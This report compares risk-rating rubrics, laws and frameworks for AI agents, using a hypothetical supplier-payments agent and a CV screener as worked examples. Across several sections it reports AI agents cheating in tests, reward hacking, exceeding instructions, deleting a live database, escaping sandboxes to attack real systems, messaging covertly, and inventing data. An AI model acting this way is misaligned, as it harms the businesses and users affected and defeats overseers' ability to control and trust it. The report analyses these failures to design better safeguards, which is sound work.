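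A probability range is more informative than a level for the worst cases. An assessor might write that version A has a 1–5% chance of losing more than £100,000 in the next year, instead of rating it "impact 3". That implies an expected loss of at least £1,000 to £5,000, which the finance director can compare with the cost of a lower daily limit.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on a far larger scale, asking 272 experts to divide probability among five described levels of harm for each of 24 AI risks. The method is practical, but the researchers describe the results as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and say that small changes to the descriptions could move some risks across a threshold. A loss of £100,000 should be too rare to provide much feedback, so the manufacturer can check its assessors'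 calibration by also asking them to forecast more common events, such as a wrong payment of over £1,000, and comparing the forecasts with what happens.

### Testing whether tiers predict incidents

Assessors could agree perfectly on their ratings and still be wrong about which agents cause harm. Simulations of maturity models can't show whether ratings predict harm, because whoever builds the simulation chooses how much good governance helps. Naik and colleagues have proposed a validation study for their own model, and meanwhile warn against using its levels to predict incidents.

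In a field test of a rubric such as ARC, high-tier agents would get stronger safeguards. If the safeguards work, those agents may have no more incidents than the others, and the tiers will look useless. Researchers could avoid part of this problem by scoring each deployment but withholding the score from the company, which would govern the agent under its existing procedures. They would disclose the score only if they found an immediate danger. They would also record the existing safeguards, so that they could compare agents with similar protection, and count the harmful actions that safeguards blocked.

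Two assessors would independently score every deployment before launch, using the same evidence. The researchers would define in advance what counts as an incident, such as a payment to the wrong account or a disclosure of confidential data, and record the cost of each one that occurred. They would follow each deployment for a year and count incidents per 10,000 actions as well as per agent, since a busy agent has more chances to fail. If the model, tools or permissions changed, the assessors would score the deployment again and the researchers would start a new observation period.

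Public databases of AI incidents would be a poor source of data on outcomes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the two best-known databases draw mainly on news articles and that many harms go unreported. A misdirected payment of £4,800, for example, rarely makes the news. Investigators who don't know the agents' risk tiers should instead search the same number of logs and payment records for each agent.

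The study would have to be large. If 5% of Tier 2 deployments and 15% of Tier 3 deployments had an incident in a year, the researchers would need about 140 deployments in each tier for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 1% and 3%, they would need about 770 in each. Few companies have that many deployments, so several would have to pool their results.

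The researchers should also compare the tiers with a much simpler test, such as asking only whether the agent can move money, delete data or contact outsiders without approval. If that question predicted incidents as accurately as all twelve dimensions, companies could sort their agents in minutes and spend the saved time checking safeguards.

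## What a rating leaves out: model behaviour, interacting agents and incidents

The twelve dimensions, like the simpler question about money, data and outsiders, cover what an agent can do but not how often the model inside it breaks rules. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests models for this. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

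In these tests, an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, crosses a boundary or reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

### Two agents with the same scores

Suppose the manufacturer builds version A twice, once on each of these models, with the same tools, permissions and data. Both agents get the same twelve scores in ARC, and so the same tier and safeguards. But when an invoice has no purchase order, one agent might ask the finance team for help while the other creates a matching one.

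OWASP's AIVSS includes a factor for unpredictability, but it has little effect on the score. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 and a demonstrated attack, raising that factor from 0 to 1 adds only 0.4 to a score out of 10. GovTech's register addresses model behaviour more directly, because it lists an unreliable model as a risk and requires the team to compare several models before deployment.

The developer's name is a poor substitute for a test, as a selection of Gray Swan's results shows.

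| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A vendor could therefore change the agent's behaviour drastically by replacing one Google model with another. If the tools and permissions stayed the same, a reassessment under ARC would probably still produce the same twelve scores.

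### From a test to the workplace

Tests of this kind offer the agent a shortcut, which most invoices don't, so these rates can't be applied to all of the agent's 200 payments a day. Doing so would give about 1.6 improper payments a day for the best model and 126 for the worst. If 1% of invoices offered a shortcut, the best model would cheat about once every 62 working days and the worst more than once a day. The manufacturer doesn't know the true share, so it can't predict how often either model would cheat, but it can still reasonably prefer the one with the lower rate.

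Small gaps between models mean little. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so another round of tests could easily change its rank. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

The wording of the task can matter as much as the choice of model. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that it was taking a test of "your ability" to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined ability as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the program in none of five attempts. With only five attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, but the drop from 20 out of 20 is too large to be chance.

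Hoang argues that the original instruction was ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools might count them among its abilities. The manufacturer could create the same problem by telling its agent to "get matching invoices paid promptly". If the agent then corrected a purchase order to make it match an invoice, it would be unclear whether this was cheating or initiative. The manufacturer could state in the instructions whether such edits are allowed. If they aren't, it could enforce the rule by removing the agent's permission to edit purchase orders.

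Rates measured in tests can also be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it leaves the scope of a test or does something the rules prohibit. Another model checks each run for these cases, and the institute treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some. A model's objections don't necessarily stop it from cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a model that raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

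Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game alignment tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them, but privacy doesn't help if a model has learned to behave well whenever a task looks like a test.

Rates differ between tests too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents chances to skip checks or to tamper with the functions that grade them. The 13 models it tested cheated in 0% to 13.9% of cases, a much narrower range than Gray Swan's. The models and tasks were different, so this doesn't show that either set of rates is wrong. Tightening the environment reduced the cheating, so software limits on the manufacturer's payments agent may partly make up for a weaker model.

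### Rare mistakes that cost the most

A cheating rate counts a trivial shortcut the same as a costly one. Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke estimate the cost of agents' mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions in *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*. The costliest 10% of sessions accounted for 57% of the total, and the costliest 1% for 20%. A developer could train away most of the low-cost mistakes and report a much lower rate while leaving a large part of the harm in place.

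The worst case is also hard to estimate. Two statistical curves fit the data best. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest session would typically cost about $10,000 under one curve and about $760,000 under the other. The existing sessions aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and a company's own pilot would contain far fewer. For payments, at least, the manufacturer can cap its losses with a daily limit that the bank enforces.

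The Decoder reports a related warning from UK AISI that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays constant. More capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage when they work. An agent could therefore become more dangerous even if its cheating rate and ARC scores stay the same.

Testing the agent at the approval gate would be more useful than adding model behaviour to ARC as a thirteenth dimension, which would not change version A's rating because it is in the top tier whatever its model. The team could run the chosen model, with its real instructions and tools, through 300 invoices that each offer a chance to take a shortcut, such as a missing order or an easily overlooked duplicate. If the agent took no shortcuts, its true rate of taking such shortcuts would probably be below 1%.

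It should test resistance to forged invoices separately, because the model that takes the fewest shortcuts may not be the one that best resists forgery. Faisal reports a very different ranking for resistance to hidden instructions, with Google's newest Gemini models among the strongest.

### Work that nobody can list in advance

A team can plant shortcuts only in work it can foresee. Suppose the manufacturer wants to replace version A with a general finance assistant. Clerks could ask it to pay an invoice, chase a refund, query a tax charge or renegotiate a late fee. If the assistant had the same mailbox, records and payment access as version A, it could get the same twelve scores, although it would do many things version A never attempts.

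In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe assessing the risks of general-purpose agents as an open problem. Conventional risk assessment requires someone to list all of a system's activities and assess each one before launch. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose agent, because it works out what to do from each request and may handle the same request differently each time. Many agents never get past the experimental stage because assessors refuse to authorise behaviour that they can't characterise.

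The usual response is to narrow the agent's scope until a conventional assessment fits. Version A, which reads, matches, emails and pays, is already this narrow. Companies can get a lot of value from such agents when the volume is high, but they give up the flexibility that made an agent attractive, and some of the remaining work might suit ordinary automation.

Reid and colleagues also suggest changing how assessment works, for example by approving the agent's plans instead of the agent. The assistant might propose to email a supplier, wait for a corrected invoice and then pay £2,300, and a clerk would approve or reject the whole sequence. This would suit occasional, high-stakes work, but hundreds of plans a day would soon overload the clerks. It also works only if the agent then does what it proposed. The manufacturer could enforce the last step by issuing a credential that permits one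 payment of £2,300 to that supplier.

Organisations can also treat the agent like an apprentice and let evidence build up over time, much as in the World Economic Forum's staged approval. But the evidence has to come from the kind of work the agent will do. Three thousand correctly paid invoices are very little evidence of how the assistant would negotiate a late fee.

Neither alternative is ready to replace a scoring rubric. For now, the manufacturer would do better to keep version A narrow and let the general assistant draft, search and explain without access to payments.

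### Sound agents that fail together

Even narrow agents can fail when they depend on one another. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request accurately but without the departure airport or class of travel. A separate booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, so the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

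The payments agent could fail in the same way if the manufacturer split it into three agents. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for £4,800 and a credit note for £1,200. The reading agent summarises the invoice correctly but doesn't mention the credit, and the matching agent finds a purchase order for £4,800. The paying agent then sends £4,800 instead of £3,600, even though each agent would pass a test on its own.

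Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents exchange a form with fixed fields instead of free text. The form here would need a field for credits, and the paying agent would have to stop if that field was empty. This is an easy fix for missing information, but it doesn't help when the reading agent enters the wrong number.

Failures like these appear to be common. In one study that Reid and colleagues cite, roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between the agents. Another study they cite tested a chain of agents that planned, executed and criticised. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The manufacturer therefore shouldn't count the second and third agents as checks on the first unless it has tested whether they catch the first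 agent's errors.

Agents can also mislead one another through shared files without exchanging a message. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one invented a list of 93 contacts. Another looked for the list, didn't find it and created an empty file with a suitable name. The others took this file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Similarly, in accounts payable, one agent might create a supplier record as a placeholder and another might treat it as verified.

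ARC gives a group of agents the tier of its highest-rated member, whether the agents exchange free text or use a strict format, so the manufacturer has to test the assembled system to learn anything about the connections. It could give the matching agent a corrupted amount, or delay a reply from the supplier records, and see whether the paying agent stops.

Such tests take a lot of work. The team has to repeat each one because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents. The manufacturer also cannot include the agents that suppliers may use to answer its emails. Reid and colleagues see a wide gap between what today's simplified tests cover and what happens in use. That gap is another reason to keep the number of connected agents small.

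### Many agents on one model

A company might have a second agent check every payment for errors. The check is much weaker if both agents run on the same model, because they are likely to misread the same invoice in the same way. Using different models only partly solves this. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Some of that agreement would arise by chance on questions with few possible answers. It still matters to the company, because a clerk who would be alerted by conflicting answers would see matching wrong ones as confirmation.

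Agents that discuss a case can make this worse by drifting towards the apparent majority view. Reid and colleagues suggest having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers, and using models from different developers. The imaginary list spread in AI Village even though its models came from different developers. For payments, an ordinary program that compares the account number with the supplier's record is a better check than a second opinion from any model.

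The same weakness affects deployments that never interact. Suppose the manufacturer runs ten agents, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in any month. It should expect an average of 0.2 failures a month. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is practically zero. If every failure comes from a flaw in a model that all ten share, the average is the same, but all ten fail together about once every four years.

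Ten individual ratings would be identical in both cases. The difference matters for contingency planning, because five clerks might cover for one failed agent but not for ten. The inventory of agents should therefore record which model each one uses. The manufacturer could also test a second model in advance for its most important agents, and practise running accounts payable for a day without any agents.

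### Four incidents against the rubrics

Real failures are another way to test the rubrics. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it, deleted a live database. Reid and colleagues cite a user's account of it on X.

An honest assessment under ARC could have put such an agent in Tier 3. The agent would score 3 for blast radius if the database served the public, and 3 for reversibility if nobody had a working backup. A team that copied Liu and colleagues' coding-assistant profile would have settled on Tier 2, because that profile describes a tool that only suggests code. The action authority score would not have helped much either, because deleting a database arguably counts as changing content, which scores 2, the same as editing a memo.

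Most Tier 3 safeguards would have made little difference. Outside validation might have found the excessive access before launch, but continuous monitoring would only have recorded the deletion, and a kill switch is too slow to stop a command that takes seconds. GovTech's Level 0 requirement that a person confirm irreversible tool actions addresses this failure far better, as long as software enforces it. It would be better still to let the agent work on a copy of the database and give it no credentials for the live one.

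In June 2026, an OpenAI agent exposed a different gap when it got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government wasn't told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A prior rating might have identified the danger, depending on what OpenAI believed the agent could reach. If OpenAI knew that the agent could contact outside systems, the agent would have scored 3 for system reach and been in the top tier. But assessors score data sensitivity from the data an agent is supposed to handle, and none would have listed health records. The people who ran the portal had not deployed the agent, so they had no rating to consult and no say in its safeguards.

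ARC's top tier includes reporting to regulators, which might have shortened the three-month delay but would not have prevented the breach. Restricting network connections to approved addresses might have prevented it. The manufacturer also needs a plan for telling outsiders about incidents that affect them, even though its stakes are far lower. If version A emails one supplier's prices to another, the manufacturer should already have decided who will tell the first supplier and how soon.

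In the remaining two incidents, the agents were taking tests. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

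OpenAI had a similar failure in July, when agents taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes agents from both developers reaching real companies from supposedly secure environments. Faisal adds that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although they were supposed to stay isolated from one another.

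An honest assessor would probably have rated these tests too low. On paper, an agent in a sealed environment reaches one internal system and can harm nobody outside it. Each of OpenAI's agents would also have scored 1 for control authority, since it was supposed to work alone. The assessor would have correctly scored a description that turned out to be false. The manufacturer's grid has the same flaw, because it allows a sandbox under any level of governance, even with no written rules and no owner.

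The best safeguard is therefore to check the description itself. Before each test, someone other than the builder should confirm that the environment can't reach anything outside, and an alarm should stop the test if a connection appears. For the payments agent, this person would try to send £1 from the sandbox and check that the bank refuses. The World Economic Forum's gates come close to this by requiring working controls before launch, but its sandbox tests happen earlier, while the team is still gathering the evidence.

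Neither ARC nor the Cloud Security Alliance's formula includes what Anthropic called recklessness. Evaluators could test for it by giving an agent signs that a supposedly simulated system is real and checking whether the agent stops to ask.

### Hindsight and the incidents nobody reports

It is easy to score reversibility at 3 after the database has been lost. Khoo and colleagues rate the likelihood of that failure at 4 because a coding agent had already caused it. An assessor working before the first case might have chosen 1 or 2 and dropped the risk from the list. Hindsight has probably also made the scores given here to past incidents higher than those a busy team would have given at the time.

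A rubric that puts most agents in the top tier will appear to have predicted most incidents. Suppose 80 of a company's 100 agents are in Tier 3, and an agent's tier is unrelated to how often it fails. The chance that three separate incidents all involve Tier 3 agents is still 51%. To test the rubric, researchers would have to give assessors descriptions written before each incident, mix in similar deployments that had no incident, and hide which ones had incidents.

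The reported cases are also skewed, because companies worried about their reputations don't disclose failures that aren't already public, as Reid and colleagues explain. They tend to be dramatic, such as the deleted database or an assistant that erased a Meta researcher's inbox. Records of subtle failures that staff find and fix internally would be more useful for improving safeguards, but nobody collects them across companies.

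Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* is a larger collection of users' complaints, and it gives some idea of what the famous cases leave out. It contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, taken from public posts and sorted by a language model.

| Harm | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible: no real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor: recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
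| Significant: real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe: irreversible or critical | 121 | 3.4% |
| Not rated | 27 | 0.7% |

The most common complaint, in 43.4% of reports, was overeagerness, meaning that an agent did more than its user wanted. Only 6.0% involved the kind of cheating that Gray Swan measures, so a model with a low cheating rate might still exceed its instructions in other ways. Nobody has verified the reports, and they come largely from programmer communities, so they provide little evidence about agents doing other work, such as accounts payable. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sessions had no problems.

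The manufacturer can count both failures and uneventful payments in its own records. If version A makes 4,000 payments in a month and the bank blocks six attempts to pay unlisted accounts, about one in every 670 of the agent's attempted payments is forbidden. No money would be lost, and no incident database would include the blocked attempts.

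## How laws, government questionnaires and developers' frameworks rate the same agent

EU law classifies an AI system by its purpose, so the payments that the bank blocks would not affect the agent's classification. The law's list of high-risk purposes includes ranking job applicants but does not include paying suppliers.

To compare the official rubrics with the voluntary ones, suppose the manufacturer also uses a CV-screening assistant. It reads the applications for a vacancy, compares them with the job description and gives a recruiter a ranked shortlist. It can't edit a record, send an email or reject anyone, and the recruiter decides whom to interview.

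### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act has four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, sets transparency rules for some others, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. It applies to providers that put AI systems into service in the EU, even if the provider is based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name.

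Article 6 of the EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside safety assessment. The second is when its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, credit and policing. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, so a use that isn't on it can't be high-risk under the second case, however much damage it could do.

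The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the employment entry includes analysing and filtering job applications, so the CV screener is on the list. Paying suppliers matches none of the listed uses, and the payments agent isn't a safety component, so neither version A nor version B is high-risk. Raising version A's limit from £5,000 to £5 million wouldn't change its classification.

The approval step that separates the two versions doesn't affect the Act's classification either. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement can't change what a system is for, so it can't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for systems in that class. In ARC, by contrast, the same approval step moved the payments agent from Tier 3 to Tier 2.

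Some duties under the Act still apply to the payments agent. Its provider must normally ensure that people who deal with it directly know they are dealing with AI, which matters for the emails to suppliers. The manufacturer must also take measures to help its staff understand AI, although *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, doesn't require any particular level of knowledge.

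### Why the CV screener can't use the exemption

A provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work for someone else's assessment or improves work that a person has finished. A tool that only converts CVs to a common format might qualify.

The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate them. Ranking applicants by their likely suitability is clearly profiling, so the agent can't use the exemption even though the recruiter makes the final decision. Angene (2026) makes the same point to employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

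The manufacturer also could not avoid the high-risk category by splitting the work among three agents, one to extract qualifications, one to score them and one to order the names. The Commission treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. This resembles ARC's rule that a group takes the tier of its highest-rated member, but the EU rule can apply even if every agent would look harmless alone. A separate agent that books interview rooms after the recruiter has chosen candidates would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

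Under EU law, the provider classifies its own system, supervised by national authorities. If the system is high-risk, the provider must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, keep logs, and make it accurate, secure and open to human oversight. The provider of a CV screener then checks its own compliance, because biometrics is the only Annex III use in which outside assessment bodies have a role. A high-risk classification therefore brings binding duties but often no independent test, whereas the independent validation that ARC recommends for its top tier is voluntary.

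### How a payments agent could become high-risk

A small change of purpose could put the payments agent on the list. For example, the manufacturer might want it to check suppliers' creditworthiness before paying a deposit. The Commission's draft excludes systems that assess only companies, using their accounts and other business data. But sole traders count as natural persons, so the agent could be high-risk if it also examined a self-employed designer's personal finances.

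A safeguard could have the same effect. If the agent scored how well each clerk caught planted faulty drafts, it might fall under the employment entry, which also covers monitoring and evaluating workers. The manufacturer could avoid this by having a manager review the results and not using any AI system to evaluate individual clerks.

If a vendor presents a general-purpose agent as suitable for almost any office task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the agent's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. This puts pressure on vendors to define what their agents are for, which would also help buyers rate a deployment.

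A buyer can also take on a provider's duties by changing an agent's purpose. If the manufacturer bought an agent to answer internal questions and then used it to rank job applicants, the manufacturer would become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Act, the original vendor would then have to supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that the product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A cautious vendor may well state this, which would leave the manufacturer with a provider's duties but without the vendor's information.

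### Dates and unfinished guidance

The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was the delay in technical standards that would tell providers how to comply. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published one such standard, on quality management, according to Marcelin (2026) of the European Parliament's research service in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*.

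The Commission's draft guidelines, published for consultation in May 2026, are the best available indication of how authorities will read the list. Even the final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027, but a transitional rule exempts private companies' systems already in service before that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A CV screener launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, while an identical one launched a month later would be covered immediately. Agents may lose this exemption sooner than older software because vendors often replace their models, though it isn't settled which replacements would count as a significant change.

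### Government questionnaires in Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government considers a system's purpose and also scores the system. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make administrative decisions about people, or to help officials make them. Answers about matters such as the data, the algorithm and the people affected add up to a raw impact score, while answers about consultation and safeguards add up to a mitigation score.

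In the 2025 version, a department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points may deduct 15% from its raw impact score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level.

| Score | Level | Can the system decide without direct human involvement? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Yes |
| 26–50% | II | Yes |
| 51–75% | III | No, a person makes the final decision |
| 76–100% | IV | No, a person makes the final decision |

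Suppose a department's hiring tool has a raw score of 55%. With 79% of the mitigation points, it stays at 55%, which is Level III. With 80%, it drops to about 47%, which is Level II, so one more favourable answer about safeguards could remove the most important safeguard, the requirement for a person to make the final decision. The deduction is limited, though, and a tool with a raw score of 65% would stay at Level III whatever its mitigation score.

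Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, so they are as tempted as companies to score leniently. But they must also publish the results, which lets outsiders challenge their answers. Higher levels require stricter peer review and more senior approval. A manufacturer could similarly show each assessment to the staff whom the agent affects.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, gives US government agencies a test for their own AI that doesn't use a score. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The examples include access to employment, credit and government services. As in the EU, having a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of this class.

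An agency's CV screener would be high-impact if recruiters relied mainly on its ranking. If they read every application and used the ranking only to decide which to read first, the agency could argue that the screener wasn't high-impact. Whether the ranking is the "principal basis" for a decision thus depends on how recruiters use it, which may change after the assessment. A recruiter who reads every application when there are 30 might stop at the top 50 when there are 900.

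High-impact systems need testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Version A probably wouldn't count as high-impact in an agency's accounts office, because an ordinary supplier payment rarely affects anyone's rights or safety.

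### Guidance with no top class

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and assigns no class. It sorts an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the payments agent, the manufacturer might name an owner, list who could lose money, measure the rate of wrong payments and then decide whether to lower the limit.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) objects that the framework contains no metric or threshold, so an organisation can follow it completely and still not know whether its agent is reliable. The paper also finds no concepts in the framework for an agent's autonomy, actions or operating limits. The objection is fair as far as ratings go, but a framework for every kind of AI could hardly set one acceptable error rate, and this one leaves room for others to add detail.

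The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2026, does part of this by adapting the four functions to agents. It focuses more on how independently an agent acts and whether people can still oversee and stop it. For the manufacturer, this is a better starting list than the general framework, but like that framework, it leaves the organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

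US bank regulators once took a more demanding approach to models. In SR 11-7, issued in 2011, they told banks to have people independent of a model's developers test it and challenge its assumptions. That guidance was written for quantitative models, such as those that estimate a borrower's chance of defaulting. SR 26-2 replaced it in April 2026 and excludes generative and agentic AI.

A bank that used version A would therefore find no specific tests for it in the guidance on model risk, but that doesn't mean the agent is safe. Hsu and colleagues explain that regulators expect banks to rely on their broader risk-management practices, which gives banks more freedom but leaves them unsure what an examiner will want to see. Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that regulates US national banks, which gives this view some credibility, but the paper also proposes a product to fill the gap.

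### Developers' thresholds for dangerous models

AI developers' rubrics cover a very different kind of risk. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks whether a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI's own improvement. A model rated "high" in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "critical" also needs them during development.

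Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model had reached the policy's capability threshold. A manufacturer could similarly restrict an agent's access to the company's bank account if it could not rule out severe harm.

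The main difference is the size of the harm. OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the £25,000 daily maximum suggested earlier, version A would take more than 10,000 years to lose that much money, even if every payment went to forgers.

These frameworks also rate the model, so versions A and B and the CV screener would all have the same rating if they ran on the same model. A rating for cyber capability doesn't indicate whether an agent will pay the wrong supplier. The rating could still matter to the manufacturer, because a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software may also be better at getting around a badly enforced limit.

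The developer assesses the model and decides whether to release it. Most customers couldn't repeat its tests of whether the model would help someone design a pathogen, so a deploying organisation has to leave that risk largely to the developer and to governments.

### A testable claim about one deployment

The Agent Reliability Profile, by Hsu and colleagues, is a working draft from September 2026, designed for financial services. It is meant to rate whether this particular agent stays within its limits, which is what the manufacturer most wants to know. An organisation makes a claim with four parts and then tests it, rather than assigning a risk class.

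The first part is an autonomy tier, from T0 for an agent that only reads or suggests to T4 for one that acts without approval within limits enforced by software. The second is the operating domain, meaning the task, data, customers and country. The third lists the classes of action the agent may and may not take, from reading (A1) to creating other agents (A12). The fourth is the set of controls around the agent. The two example agents might have these profiles.

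| Part of the claim | Version A | Version B | CV screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | T4 for payments up to £5,000, if software blocks larger ones | T2 for payments, if clerks really check them | T0 |
| Domain | Matched invoices from approved suppliers | The same | Applications for advertised vacancies |
| Permitted actions | Read, analyse, email, move funds | Read, analyse, draft, email | Read, analyse, recommend |
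| Prohibited actions | Edit suppliers' bank details | Move funds, edit suppliers' bank details | Contact or reject applicants |
| Main controls | Limits enforced by the bank, tested stop procedure | Clerk's approval, no bank credentials | Read-only access, recruiter's decision |

The researchers rate moving funds as irreversible and external emails as hard to reverse. Based on actions alone, they consider a read-only agent that runs by itself less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. By that measure, the CV screener is safer than version B, although EU law treats it as the riskier of the two. They add that access to sensitive data can considerably raise the risk of a read-only agent.

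Version B's T2 rating is also doubtful, because at that tier a person approves every material action, and nobody approves Version B's emails. Hsu and colleagues describe a more restricted agent, a hypothetical one that handles payment exceptions at a bank. It reads, analyses, drafts and updates internal notes, but it may not move funds or contact outsiders.

The tier depends on evidence of what people do, drawn from review times, rejection rates and planted errors. If the approval log shows that clerks accept everything within seconds, the agent belongs in T3 even though the software still requires a click. Most autonomy scales would leave the rating unchanged. Hsu and colleagues warn that such records need safeguards against punitive use, and EU employment rules reflect the same concern.

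Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 agent that stops safely when something goes wrong may be less risky than a lower-tier T3 agent that hands the problem to an inattentive person. ARC can't reflect this because it puts every agent at its highest autonomy level in the top tier. The argument is weaker for version A, because stopping it doesn't recover a payment already made.

### How much evidence stands behind the claim

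The same profile can be based on any of three levels of evidence. At Level 1, the organisation compiles it from documents and settings without running the agent. Even this can expose a conflict, such as a read-only policy for an agent whose credential allows editing. At Level 2, the organisation tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 a qualified outsider runs the tests.

Each of the four parts has its own level, and the headline is the lowest:

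Headline level = min(autonomy, domain, actions, controls)

If an outside assessor verified version A's permissions (3), the manufacturer tested its autonomy and domain (2 each), and nobody tested the controls (1), the headline figure would be 1, although the average is 2.

Tests include ordinary invoices, unclear instructions, broken tools, hidden commands and cases outside the domain. For example, the agent might make a routine transfer correctly but fail to stop when an amount exceeds its authority. The assessors repeat the runs and report the results separately, without a combined score. The profile also has floors, which are conditions the agent must meet however good its average result. An agent that matched 99.9% of invoices but once tried to change a supplier's bank details could get no profile.

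A profile expires after a set time or a material change, whichever comes first. The profiles in the paper's two worked examples last one month, rather than the three months suggested earlier for reviewing version A. Retesting one payments agent every month would be expensive, but running the test invoices automatically would reduce the cost.

When a company builds many agents on one platform, rating each agent separately doesn't reveal the weaknesses they share. BNY, a US bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. Hsu and colleagues propose a separate profile for the platform, which would limit what any of its agents can do. If one agent exceeded this limit, every agent profile that relied on the platform's profile would become void. This would make a shared weakness visible, but it could also suspend hundreds of harmless agents along with a dangerous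 one.

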